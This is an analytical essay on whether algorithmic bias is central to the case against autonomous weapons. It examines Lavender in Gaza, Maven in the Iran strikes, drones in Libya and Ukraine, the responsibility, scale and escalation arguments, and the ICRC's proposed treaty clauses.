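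Automation bias then weakened the human check. One officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept relying on automated outputs even when other information contradicted them. The officers said they also stopped checking because the army no longer required it, and several understood that they should treat Lavender's result as an order. Training officers to be more sceptical would achieve little if their commanders gave them no time to check the results.

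### Signature strikes

The United States had already carried out "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked people because their patterns of behaviour resembled those of militants, without knowing who they were. *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (Acheson, 2025) describes how the US military collected video, emails, social media posts and phone data and used algorithms to search them for patterns. Acheson, who directs the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, attributes thousands of civilian casualties to the practice.

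For signature strikes, people could decide what a militant looked like without a machine learning model, and they too used sex and age as a shortcut. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the Obama administration, when it counted civilian deaths, in effect treated all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them afterwards. Software trained on such records would learn from dead civilians labelled as combatants.

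This history suggests that correcting an algorithm would not be enough to remove the bias, since officials made the same assumption about men without using an algorithm. Lavender's scale was new. A drone crew has to watch the people it may attack, whereas Lavender scored almost an entire population. According to Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers have said publicly that digital tools let them generate as many targets in days as they previously had in a year.

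### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and lets staff plan strikes in a single program. Like Lavender, it is a decision-support system. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is only one part of Maven (Defense One, 2026). According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, Maven with Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

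That morning, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm, but had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Guard naval installation. It had been inside the compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times.

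Nobody has established publicly whether AI picked out the school. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working from outdated information. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that the two main failures investigators found were that staff missed an analyst's note about changes at the site and that military computer systems did not share data. But Bloomberg has reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The headline of Erfan's (2026) summary of a Bloomberg investigation, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes too far, because the officials Bloomberg cited listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Members of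 Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but by late October the Pentagon had not published them.

These accounts describe old information about a building and a review that failed to correct it, and none describes a bias against any group. A system that treated every group alike could have made the same mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that it is too narrow to ask only whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target, since such systems are part of a larger process involving people, data and procedures. That seems right, and it makes Minab mainly a case about the duty to verify targets. US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva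 World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), expanded its use of AI to check intelligence.

### The argument that targeting is classification

Lavender provides the best evidence for the view that bias is inseparable from the weapon. To select a human target, an attacker has to place a person in a class, such as fighter or civilian, and somebody must first decide what identifies its members. Those decisions determine whom the weapon attacks, so on this view it makes little sense to regulate the weapon and leave bias to the engineers.

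Bode (2024), who studies war at the University of Southern Denmark, finds bias in the data, in design and development, and in use. The people who label examples and choose features bring their own assumptions. Use can reinforce the bias, because people act on skewed outputs and record the results as new data. If soldiers kill a civilian whom the software has flagged and record him as a fighter, the next version may learn from the false record. Bode concludes that technical solutions cannot be enough, since the bias comes from society. She also wants technology companies to change their working culture and employ a wider range of people. These changes may be worthwhile, but they would take years, and a more diverse team could still be ordered to label civil defence workers as operatives.

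UNIDIR reaches a similar view through engineering. Developers have to tell a learning system what to optimise, and so pass on their own values. For a weapon, they would have to decide how much worse it is to hit a civilian than to miss a fighter. UNIDIR also connects bias with human control, which requires people to predict what a weapon will do or to step in when it goes wrong. Hidden biases make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict. A legal review may not catch them, because a test in one known setting reveals little about how the weapon will behave in another.

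Writers on gender, race and disability ask who would suffer from these errors. Bode warns that a system could mistake civilians for combatants because of their age, gender or skin tone. A weapon that judged threats by movement might also misread someone who uses a wheelchair or cannot raise both hands to surrender. Acheson argues that bias could also be deliberate, since a developer could program a weapon to attack people with particular markers of identity. Greater accuracy would then make the weapon more harmful, because it would find more of the people it was programmed to attack.

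Acheson also says Lavender categorised all men as militants, and calls this gender-based violence. The officers' accounts support the narrower claim that being male was enough to confirm a suspicion the software had already raised. Acheson was speaking at a UN event that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) hosted with Germany. SIPRI's own work from 2024 and 2025 examines how bias appears in military systems and what this means for compliance with the law.

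Another proposal would make freedom from algorithmic bias a legal standard for autonomous weapons, in addition to distinction, proportionality and precautions. This has some basis in existing law, since IHL already prohibits adverse distinction on grounds such as race, sex and religion. But no useful weapon could meet the standard if it were taken literally. UNIDIR suggests that arguably only a random number generator would be free of every bias, and a weapon that chose its victims at random would be plainly unlawful. An imperfect weapon also usually cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once, as the targeting example showed. Unless the standard stated a limit, such as a maximum false positive rate for every group of civilians, it would in effect be a complete ban.

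### How little anyone has measured

Such a limit would require error rates for different groups of civilians, which no army appears to have published for a targeting system used in war. The sample of Lavender's targets produced a single overall figure, with no breakdown by age, occupation or district.

Bode therefore relies on civilian research, including *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial gender classifiers on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These figures cannot show how often a system like Lavender would mistake a civilian's phone records for a militant's.

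Armed forces may not have records of which strikes used AI. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later admitted killing him unintentionally. According to Airwars, the military now says it cannot tell whether any specific strike relied on machine learning. Without that information, it cannot work out how often AI-assisted strikes hit the wrong person or whether these mistakes affect some groups more than others.

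### Bias, permissive rules and volume

The officers' accounts allow a rough test of how much bias contributed to the harm in Gaza. One officer gave the example of a house containing one Hamas operative and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 1,000 such houses, everyone inside dies, and 90% of the men Lavender marks are operatives. In the 900 houses where Lavender is right, 9,000 civilians die. In the other 100, the marked man is a civilian who dies with ten others, which adds 1,100 deaths and brings the civilian total to 10,100.

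If Lavender made no mistakes and the army cancelled those 100 strikes, 9,000 civilians would still die, about 11% fewer. If the army attacked 100 real operatives instead, 10,000 would die, only 1% fewer. Spreading the same number of errors more evenly between groups would not reduce the number of deaths.

Real strikes varied, but the officers' experience suggests that the rules on civilian deaths mattered more than Lavender's errors. One officer said that when the army cut the limit for a junior suspect from 15 civilians to five, his unit could no longer bomb a house with the whole family at home. The army later raised the limit again. A US general quoted by +972 Magazine said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero in the American campaign against Islamic State.

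Automation accounted for much of the large number of targets, whether or not the software was biased. Before the war, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers could investigate each one individually. After 7 October it began bombing operatives of any rank in their homes, and it could not identify tens of thousands of people by hand. One officer recalled that if a strike did not go ahead, another 36,000 targets were waiting. RUSI concludes that the evidence points to the army using AI more for speed than for accuracy.

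Bias caused a smaller share of the harm, but it did put police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives on the list. Errors about phones are harder to classify. One officer said that most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when an operative had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, whom the army then bombed. More up-to-date information could prevent such errors even if the model remained biased. Human Rights Watch also objects that the law presumes people are civilians, while a system that rates everyone for suspicion starts from the opposite presumption. This objection would apply even if the system were perfectly accurate.

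People who think bias is inseparable from the weapon can object that this division is too sharp, because the loose definition of an operative was itself a permissive rule. They are right about the labels, since whether to include civil defence workers in the training data depends on whom the army may lawfully kill. An engineer who changes the label is therefore changing targeting policy. But their objection does not apply to the 15 or 20 civilians whom the army was reportedly willing to kill along with each junior suspect, because nobody had misclassified those civilians as fighters.

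## Autonomous drones in Libya and Ukraine

Officers approved each of Lavender's targets, though only after a glance. In Libya and Ukraine, drones may have attacked people or objects that nobody had individually approved as targets, although the public evidence is weaker than many headlines suggested. Some of these drones look for equipment rather than people, so they help show how much of the case against autonomous weapons depends on bias.

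### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts reported to the Security Council on the civil war in Libya. A year earlier, forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli had used Turkish weapons to drive back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the ICRC's website, quotes the panel's report. The panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers "were subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

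The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. Its Turkish manufacturer, STM, advertises machine learning software that responds to targets such as vehicles and people. In mid-2021, several news outlets concluded from the panel's report that a machine might have hunted down people on its own for the first time.

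The panel did not establish that, because its "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom. A drone's ability to attack without a link to its crew doesn't show that the crew ever let it do so. In an article from The Verge that Rešlová also reprints, James Vincent noted that nobody knew whether any of the attacks took place without a link. Vincent misread the panel when he wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the panel's text, those words refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, and the passage doesn't attribute any deaths to a Kargu-2.

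Experts disagreed about how to read the panel's account. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied that machine learning systems took part. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had. He added that missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, so it was hard to attribute any casualty to one weapon. Kallenborn conceded that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software picks the target. Investigators would need the drone's records or an account from its crew to settle the question.

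### Guidance after the link is lost

In Ukraine, the main military reason for autonomy is jamming. The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches its video and steers it by radio. Both armies flood the relevant frequencies with noise, and the link often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone is low and close to the enemy's jammers.

Terminal guidance gets around this. The operator finds and marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks it and steers into it even if the link drops. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently this was the only way either side had used machine vision on a large scale in attacks. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) likewise describes AI as having been used earlier in the war to hit targets that an operator had chosen.

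A drone with only terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, because a person has picked the particular object it will hit. That person can also verify the target before marking it. If a family walks up to the targeted truck in the final seconds, a pilot with a working link can turn the drone away, but a jammed drone will continue, as an artillery shell would.

Longer-range weapons need more automation, since they may lose contact with their operators well before anyone can see a target. A Ukrainian study from November 2026, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, describes Russian drones and missiles that can navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and keep going after they lose their operator. Some of this technology is old. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk missiles were already navigating by comparing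 the ground below with stored images. But Ukrainian intelligence now reports drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose a target.

### Reported cases of a drone choosing its target

The best-documented case is from the southern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station on 6 July 2026 and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and investigators believe that an operator had programmed it to fly to the station, where its software would choose a final target by itself. They say the software had learned to recognise propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there before reaching a tank.

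The investigators had several reasons to think the drone was autonomous. Meduza reports that it carried a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, and that none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting. Inside drones of this type, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a civilian minicomputer from the American chipmaker Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer's unencrypted contents included images of the terrain along the route and code that, according to the investigators, showed which kinds of object the drone would attack.

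A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but a drone could also fly to fixed coordinates without choosing a target. The code is therefore the most important evidence, but the public has only the Ukrainian experts' description of it. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the New York Times article. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, nevertheless called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians.

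Several journalists, including Ruberry (2026) in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, called the drone "fully" autonomous. That is somewhat misleading, because a person had chosen the petrol station and left only the final choice to the software. But if the Ukrainian account is right, the drone still counts as a LAWS, because the GGE's definition covers weapons whose users set the target's parameters in advance.

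Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an account of an earlier test from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. He said that in about mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. If so, the software selected people rather than objects, and no human took part in the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it has no such weapons in service, though it has acknowledged experiments. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza knew of no deaths from those attacks as of August.

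These remain exceptions. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that such weapons do not yet dominate the battlefield, but she considers it plausible that hundreds or thousands will be operating in Ukraine within a few years.

### A drone that attacks only tanks

A hypothetical drone can take bias out of the argument. It searches a set area, compares its camera images with the shapes of enemy tanks, and dives on a match. Like the Harpy, which targets radars, it has no category for people, so it cannot mistake men of one ethnic group for fighters more often than men of another.

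A drone that targets objects can still be biased. If it attacked pickup trucks, it might endanger farmers who drive the same model that militias in their region mount guns on. So suppose also that the drone seldom makes mistakes and that its mistakes affect everyone equally. Critics of autonomous weapons could still make at least three objections.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who should answer for an atrocity by an autonomous weapon in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own that do not justify the act. If a human being had done this, there would be a war crimes trial. Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly stand trial for the machine's act runs roughly as follows:

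1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly be responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. The designers cannot be, because they set out to build a system that makes choices they cannot predict, and the army knew this when it accepted the weapon.
3. The commander cannot be, because the order to deploy the weapon does not determine whom it attacks.
4. The machine cannot be, because nobody can punish it.
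5. There are no other candidates, so armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow recognised that an army could declare the commanding officer responsible, but wrote that officers would then sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher, 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Sparrow compared the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear the blame.

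The philosopher Michael Robillard challenges the idea of the machine that premises 2 to 4 rely on. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) presents a dilemma. If a weapon makes genuine decisions, it is a moral agent and can be responsible for them. If it does not, its behaviour results from the choices of the people who programmed, bought and launched it, and they are responsible for it. On this view, Sparrow needs a machine that decides enough to excuse everyone else but not enough to be guilty itself. Robillard's version for a general audience, the Uehiro Centre's *what the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), ends with the phrase "no killer robots, just us". Sparrow could point to his example of child soldiers, who seem to occupy this middle ground, but it is hard to see how today's drones could, since a program that matches camera images to propane tanks has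 no reasons of its own.

Premise 3 also sets a higher standard of control than armies usually require. A mortar crew cannot steer a shell after firing it, but is still responsible for where it aimed. A commander who releases the tank drone also chooses the place, the time and the risk. If tests showed that the drone hits a civilian vehicle in one of every thousand attacks, and the commander sends it over a road full of refugees, the commander can be blamed for that choice. At Zaporizhzhia, someone decided to send explosive drones to a petrol station in a city. Whether that was lawful depends mainly on the station's military use and the expected harm to bystanders, and using software does not relieve anyone of the duty to consider both.

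Criminal law leaves a narrower gap. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or sometimes recklessness, so a commander who took every reasonable precaution may not be guilty of any crime when the drone goes wrong. The same is true of a pilot whose guided bomb malfunctions, and few people would ban guided bombs for that reason. One proposal would have a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does, but blaming that officer might still be unfair. In any case, Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes the state responsible for all acts of its armed forces and liable for compensation where appropriate, though this does little for victims if the state refuses to pay. One argument in Galliott and Forge is that writers on the gap tend to frame the conditions for responsibility too broadly, and that the gap cannot justify a ban.

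The lack of evidence may be a more serious problem than the lack of a person to hold responsible. According to Small Wars Journal, a drone without a data link may leave no operator's log or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. The Ukrainian investigators were lucky that some drones failed to explode and that the drones' computers were not encrypted. States could deal with much of this by requiring a named commander for each launch and a record kept outside the drone.

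Removing bias would not close the responsibility gap. Suppose the crew of a disabled tank climbs out with raised hands. The tank drone cannot recognise a surrender, so it attacks the tank and kills the crew beside it without having classified any person. Sparrow gives a similar example. Greater accuracy would make such deaths rarer, and if a weapon never killed wrongly, there would be no wrongful deaths to answer for. The responsibility objection therefore depends partly on error, but not on who is harmed by it.

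### Scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) and elsewhere that the number of autonomous weapons used in an attack isn't limited by the number of operators. An army with 10,000 drones but only 100 pilots, each flying one drone at a time, can attack at most 100 targets at once. If the drones need no pilots, it can attack with all 10,000. Russell concludes that a small group could kill on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction, more cheaply than with nuclear weapons, while leaving buildings intact and choosing which people to kill.

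The need for pilots has limited drone operations. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones that its agents had hidden in lorries, and President Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. An autonomous version of that operation could have needed far fewer people. Computing power is not much of an obstacle to autonomy. Nvidia does not sell its Jetson Orin computer in Russia but told the New York Times that resellers offer it widely and that the company cannot trace every unit. The Insider reports that Ukrainian intelligence found one in a Russian cruise missile with a manufacturing date of March 2025, long after the West had imposed sweeping export restrictions.

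Other limits remain. People have to build, transport, arm and launch the drones, and each carries only a small charge over a limited distance. Nets, guns and interceptors stop some, and others fail on their own, as the one at Zaporizhzhia did. The reported autonomous attacks involved groups of about six and ten drones, far fewer than in Russell's scenario. Still, these limits are mostly matters of money and engineering. If a group launched 10,000 drones and nine out of ten failed, 1,000 would get through.

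Lavender showed that having a human operator does not guarantee a small number of attacks. Russell's point holds better when operators have to guide each attack than when they only click to approve it.

Removing bias does not weaken the argument, and better accuracy strengthens it, because fewer drones are wasted. The result may be less alarming for drones that attack tanks. Ten thousand of them could destroy an armoured force in an afternoon, but tanks are lawful targets, and a country facing an invasion might see this as the best reason to buy the drones. The argument is much stronger against drones that attack people, buses or the fuel tanks found in every town. It therefore supports limits on the type of target and the number of weapons under one person's command, rather than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

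### Escalation and the threshold for war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, worries about what happens when these systems interact. In *Army of None* (2018), he compares the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down by about 9% within minutes. He also describes two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon in 2011. One set its price for a biology book at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other at about 1.27 times its rival's. Each rule was harmless alone, but together they multiplied the price by almost 1.27 in every round, until the book cost more than $23 million.

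In a military version, one side's drone fires on something it classifies as a threat, the other side's drones return fire, and the fighting spreads before any officer understands what started it. Neither army can test for this beforehand because each keeps its software secret from the other. Stock exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but hostile armies have no common authority to stop the fighting. Small Wars Journal adds that once one side fields swarms that attack without approval, others will feel pressure to automate their own defences.

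A drone that targets tanks could start a war even if it identifies its target correctly. Suppose it is patrolling a tense border, detects an enemy tank that has strayed a few hundred metres across, and destroys it. A human crew might have waited for orders.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) are more concerned with governments' decisions to fight. They expect autonomous weapons to make "low intensity" conflicts between roughly equal powers more likely, and these could grow into larger wars. When a strong state uses them to attack a much weaker one, fewer of its own soldiers die, so its government faces less opposition at home to a war of aggression. They state that this can happen regardless of other ethical problems, such as the risk to civilians, and without superhuman AI, which implies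 that the danger would remain even if the weapons had no algorithmic bias.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that autonomous weapons could damage science. If the weapons give an army a large advantage, governments may compete to build them and treat AI research as a military secret, restricting what researchers can publish or share. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call such restrictions misguided and ask experts in policy and defence for transparency and caution. This is their least persuasive argument against autonomous weapons specifically, because governments have other military reasons to guard AI research, such as intelligence and cyberattacks, and would probably keep many of the same restrictions without autonomous weapons.

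Their argument that autonomous weapons lower the threshold for war is more plausible, but it already applies to remotely piloted drones. The UN panel judged that Turkish technology had been decisive in what was previously a "low-intensity, low-technology conflict" in Libya. Turkey achieved this at little risk to its own troops, whether or not any Kargu-2 chose its own target. Autonomy lowers the threshold further mainly by removing the need for many trained pilots and a secure communications link.

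Unmanned weapons can also make a crisis easier to contain. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The war in Ukraine offers little evidence either way, because Russia had already launched a full-scale invasion before autonomous drones mattered. Scharre's scenario is therefore still a prediction. It is a reasonable basis for keeping such weapons away from tense borders in peacetime, but a weaker one for banning them in a war already under way.

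### Arkin's reply and the argument from jamming

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers may shoot because they are frightened, exhausted or vengeful. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is certain, even if it is destroyed while waiting. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines in Iraq said they had mistreated civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily.

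Ronald Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", software that checks every planned attack against rules drawn from the law of war and the army's orders. It blocks the attack if any rule forbids it or if no order requires it. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, discussed the idea in a 2013 report that Rešlová reproduces in part. He noted that proponents compare such robots with human soldiers, "which is not always a very high standard", and that if robots really did better, there could be a duty to use them.

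Arkin's comparison is the right one, and it is a serious answer to people who reject these weapons only because they make mistakes. But a governor can apply a rule only to what the sensors recognise. A rule against shooting people who surrender will not help if the software cannot distinguish a surrender from an attack. Whether a strike is proportionate also depends on the military advantage at that moment, which cameras cannot detect. The software reportedly used at Zaporizhzhia recognised kinds of object, a much simpler task than judging who would die in the explosion.

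A perfect governor would shrink the responsibility gap, because there would be fewer crimes to answer for. But it would not prevent a government from launching 10,000 obedient drones, or keep two sets of obedient drones from starting a fight that neither government wanted. It also would not satisfy people who object that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity.

Jamming provides a more immediate argument for autonomy, one that also has legal force. A drone that loses its link 300 metres from a tank may crash into a house, whereas one with terminal guidance will probably hit the tank. An army that refused this technology would lose more drones and perhaps kill more civilians. But this argument only supports guiding a drone to a target that a person has already marked, not letting the drone choose the target.

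The case for letting a drone choose its own target is strongest when jamming begins so far from the front that the operator never sees a target. Even then, the operator can sometimes use a drone that trails a thin fibre-optic cable, as both armies do. Jammers can't block the video and commands the cable carries, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Where no such link is possible, a commander can still restrict the drone to a type of object and a small area that people have recently checked for civilians. The tank drone could operate under those restrictions over an empty battlefield, but a drone looking for propane tanks in a city could not.

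## The Red Cross proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban those that are unpredictable, and restrict all others. The treaty could still allow a drone that attacks only tanks, within strict limits. From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree on limits but left open whether these should be law. It then called for binding rules (ICRC, 2021) and has kept the same proposal since.

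The proposal rests on the fact that whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a commander must therefore judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. A naval officer can make that judgment for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea for ten minutes, but nobody could make it for a swarm that searches a city for targets for a day.

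The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using one to "blind firing". The ban's scope is uncertain. The clearest case is a weapon that keeps learning after launch, but the ICRC also names weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples, without specifying that they must keep learning after launch. If the ban covered every weapon with a trained image classifier, it would rule out many drones that look for tanks, and the separate ban on targeting people would prohibit few additional weapons.

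Weapons covered by neither ban could attack only certain objects, and only where no civilians are present. The proposal would also limit the duration, area and number of their attacks. As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off. Where that isn't feasible, the weapons would need a mechanism to destroy or disable themselves.

### The two clauses and the civilian bus

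In August 2026, shortly before the GGE's last session of the year, the ICRC put its main demands into treaty language. The group's draft did not ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and it no longer included a limit on targets that was still in the December 2025 version. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes one clause for the ban and another for the limit on targets.

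The first clause would forbid states to develop or use, in any circumstances, LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or LAWS whose target profile otherwise represents people. A target profile is the set of measurements, such as a shape, a heat pattern or a speed, that the weapon uses to identify a target. The quoted words follow the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, so they include a device that someone sets off by walking past. The rest of the clause covers software that searches for people at a distance by their uniforms or faces. Because the clause applies to weapons "designed or used" in this way, it would also forbid an army to use a weapon built to attack vehicles against infantry.

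The second clause would restrict LAWS to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Many other things become lawful targets only temporarily, because of where they are or how the enemy uses them. The ICRC mentions a hill, a hotel that is housing troops, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross.

The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. Suppose an army sends a drone to find that bus while soldiers are aboard, and the drone reaches it an hour later, when the passengers are commuters. The drone correctly recognises the bus and kills them. Its software has made no error and has treated no group worse than another. The commander's judgement was out of date, much as the information about the school in Minab seems to have been.

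The first clause would forbid the weapons in the reported test near Chasiv Yar, Ukraine, where drones are said to have searched for Russian soldiers and killed them. It would not cover the drone at Zaporizhzhia, whose software reportedly looked for propane tanks. The second clause would cover it, because a petrol station's fuel tank is not military by nature. Neither clause would apply to Lavender, because the ICRC's proposal excludes decision-support systems. States have not agreed to negotiate any of this as binding law. JURIST reported that in November they gave the GGE two more years for drafting.

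### Surrender, policing and armed groups

The legal basis for the first clause is the rule against attacking fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC argues that no target profile can capture all the ways people become protected. States disagree even about the white flag, which Belgium and France treat as a surrender and Canada and the United States treat as a request to talk. A sensor may not distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to shoulder it. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave his arms in pain, or crawl towards the enemy's lines for help. A swarm of weapons that recognised none of this might leave no survivors, which the ICRC warns could break the rule against denying quarter.

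Civilians raise the same difficulty. Someone who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but someone who steals them to help the enemy may lose that protection during the theft. The two thefts would look the same to a camera or a human guard, and the ICRC concedes that people already find these judgements hard. But it argues that a person can at least weigh the context, whereas a weapon can only compare what it senses with a profile written in advance.

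This is a strong argument against any weapon that exists today, but it is also partly a prediction about future software. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, which is a more cautious claim than saying they could never comply.

In war, a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep, but human rights law allows the police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A weapon that fires at whoever matches a description fails that standard even if it never misidentifies anyone, because matching a description does not make force necessary. The ICRC fears that once armies have such weapons, police forces and border guards will acquire them. This may require only a small change to existing weapons. In 2021 the ICRC described remote-controlled "sentry guns" at certain borders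 and bases that already selected human targets by themselves and, as far as it knew, needed a person only to authorise the shot. Manufacturers had offered versions that did not need this authorisation.

A sceptic could answer that states should forbid only the police to use these weapons. That narrower rule would deal with the danger if governments obeyed it. The ICRC's argument therefore also depends on the claim that weapons, once built, tend to spread despite such rules. This is plausible, because military equipment has often ended up with police forces, but on its own it would not justify denying an army a weapon that worked lawfully in battle.

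The same worry extends to armed groups, criminals and terrorists, who might buy, steal or modify the weapons. More accurate software makes this danger worse, because a militia that wanted to kill the men of one village could use it to identify them without mistakes. A treaty would not bind the militia, and the reported use of a civilian minicomputer in Russian drones suggests that governments can restrict little of the technology. But a treaty could stop states from developing, testing and stockpiling finished weapons that others could acquire. The landmine ban is a mixed precedent. The ICRC credits it with a vast decrease in victims, but admits that some military powers will not give up mines before their rivals do.

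### The dignity argument

In August the ICRC mentioned ethical concerns without developing them, and its longer legal paper leaves them aside. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which followed a meeting with philosophers, engineers and other experts, discusses them in much more detail. The central idea is that it matters how someone dies as well as whether they die, and that this includes how others reached the decision to kill them.

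The argument is strongest if we assume that the weapon is accurate and kills only enemy soldiers whom the law allows an army to kill. A soldier it targets has not been misidentified. But he is still a person, and killing a person is serious enough that somebody should consider whether to kill him in particular, with the power to decide against it. The commander who launched the weapon considered only a type of target, such as "armed men in this valley". The weapon matched sensor readings to that type, but it cannot consider anything. So the soldier dies without anyone having considered whether to kill him. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur, said that people in this position become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

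The law of war somewhat strengthens this argument, because it permits but does not require soldiers to kill enemy fighters. A sniper with a lawful shot at a frightened conscript may let him go. The ICRC points out that a human has this choice even when the target fits the description, whereas a weapon will attack whenever its programmed conditions are met. If machines did this killing, acts of mercy that the rules do not require would be lost. An engineer could program a weapon to hold fire in certain cases, but that would be another rule, made in advance for a type of person.

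Most earlier weapons treaties rest on what a weapon does to its victims. Poison gas and blinding lasers cause terrible injuries, and mines kill children. The dignity argument is unusual because it objects to the process behind the injury, and it would apply even if the wound were identical to one from a soldier's rifle. The argument therefore doesn't depend on algorithmic bias, but nobody can support it with casualty figures.

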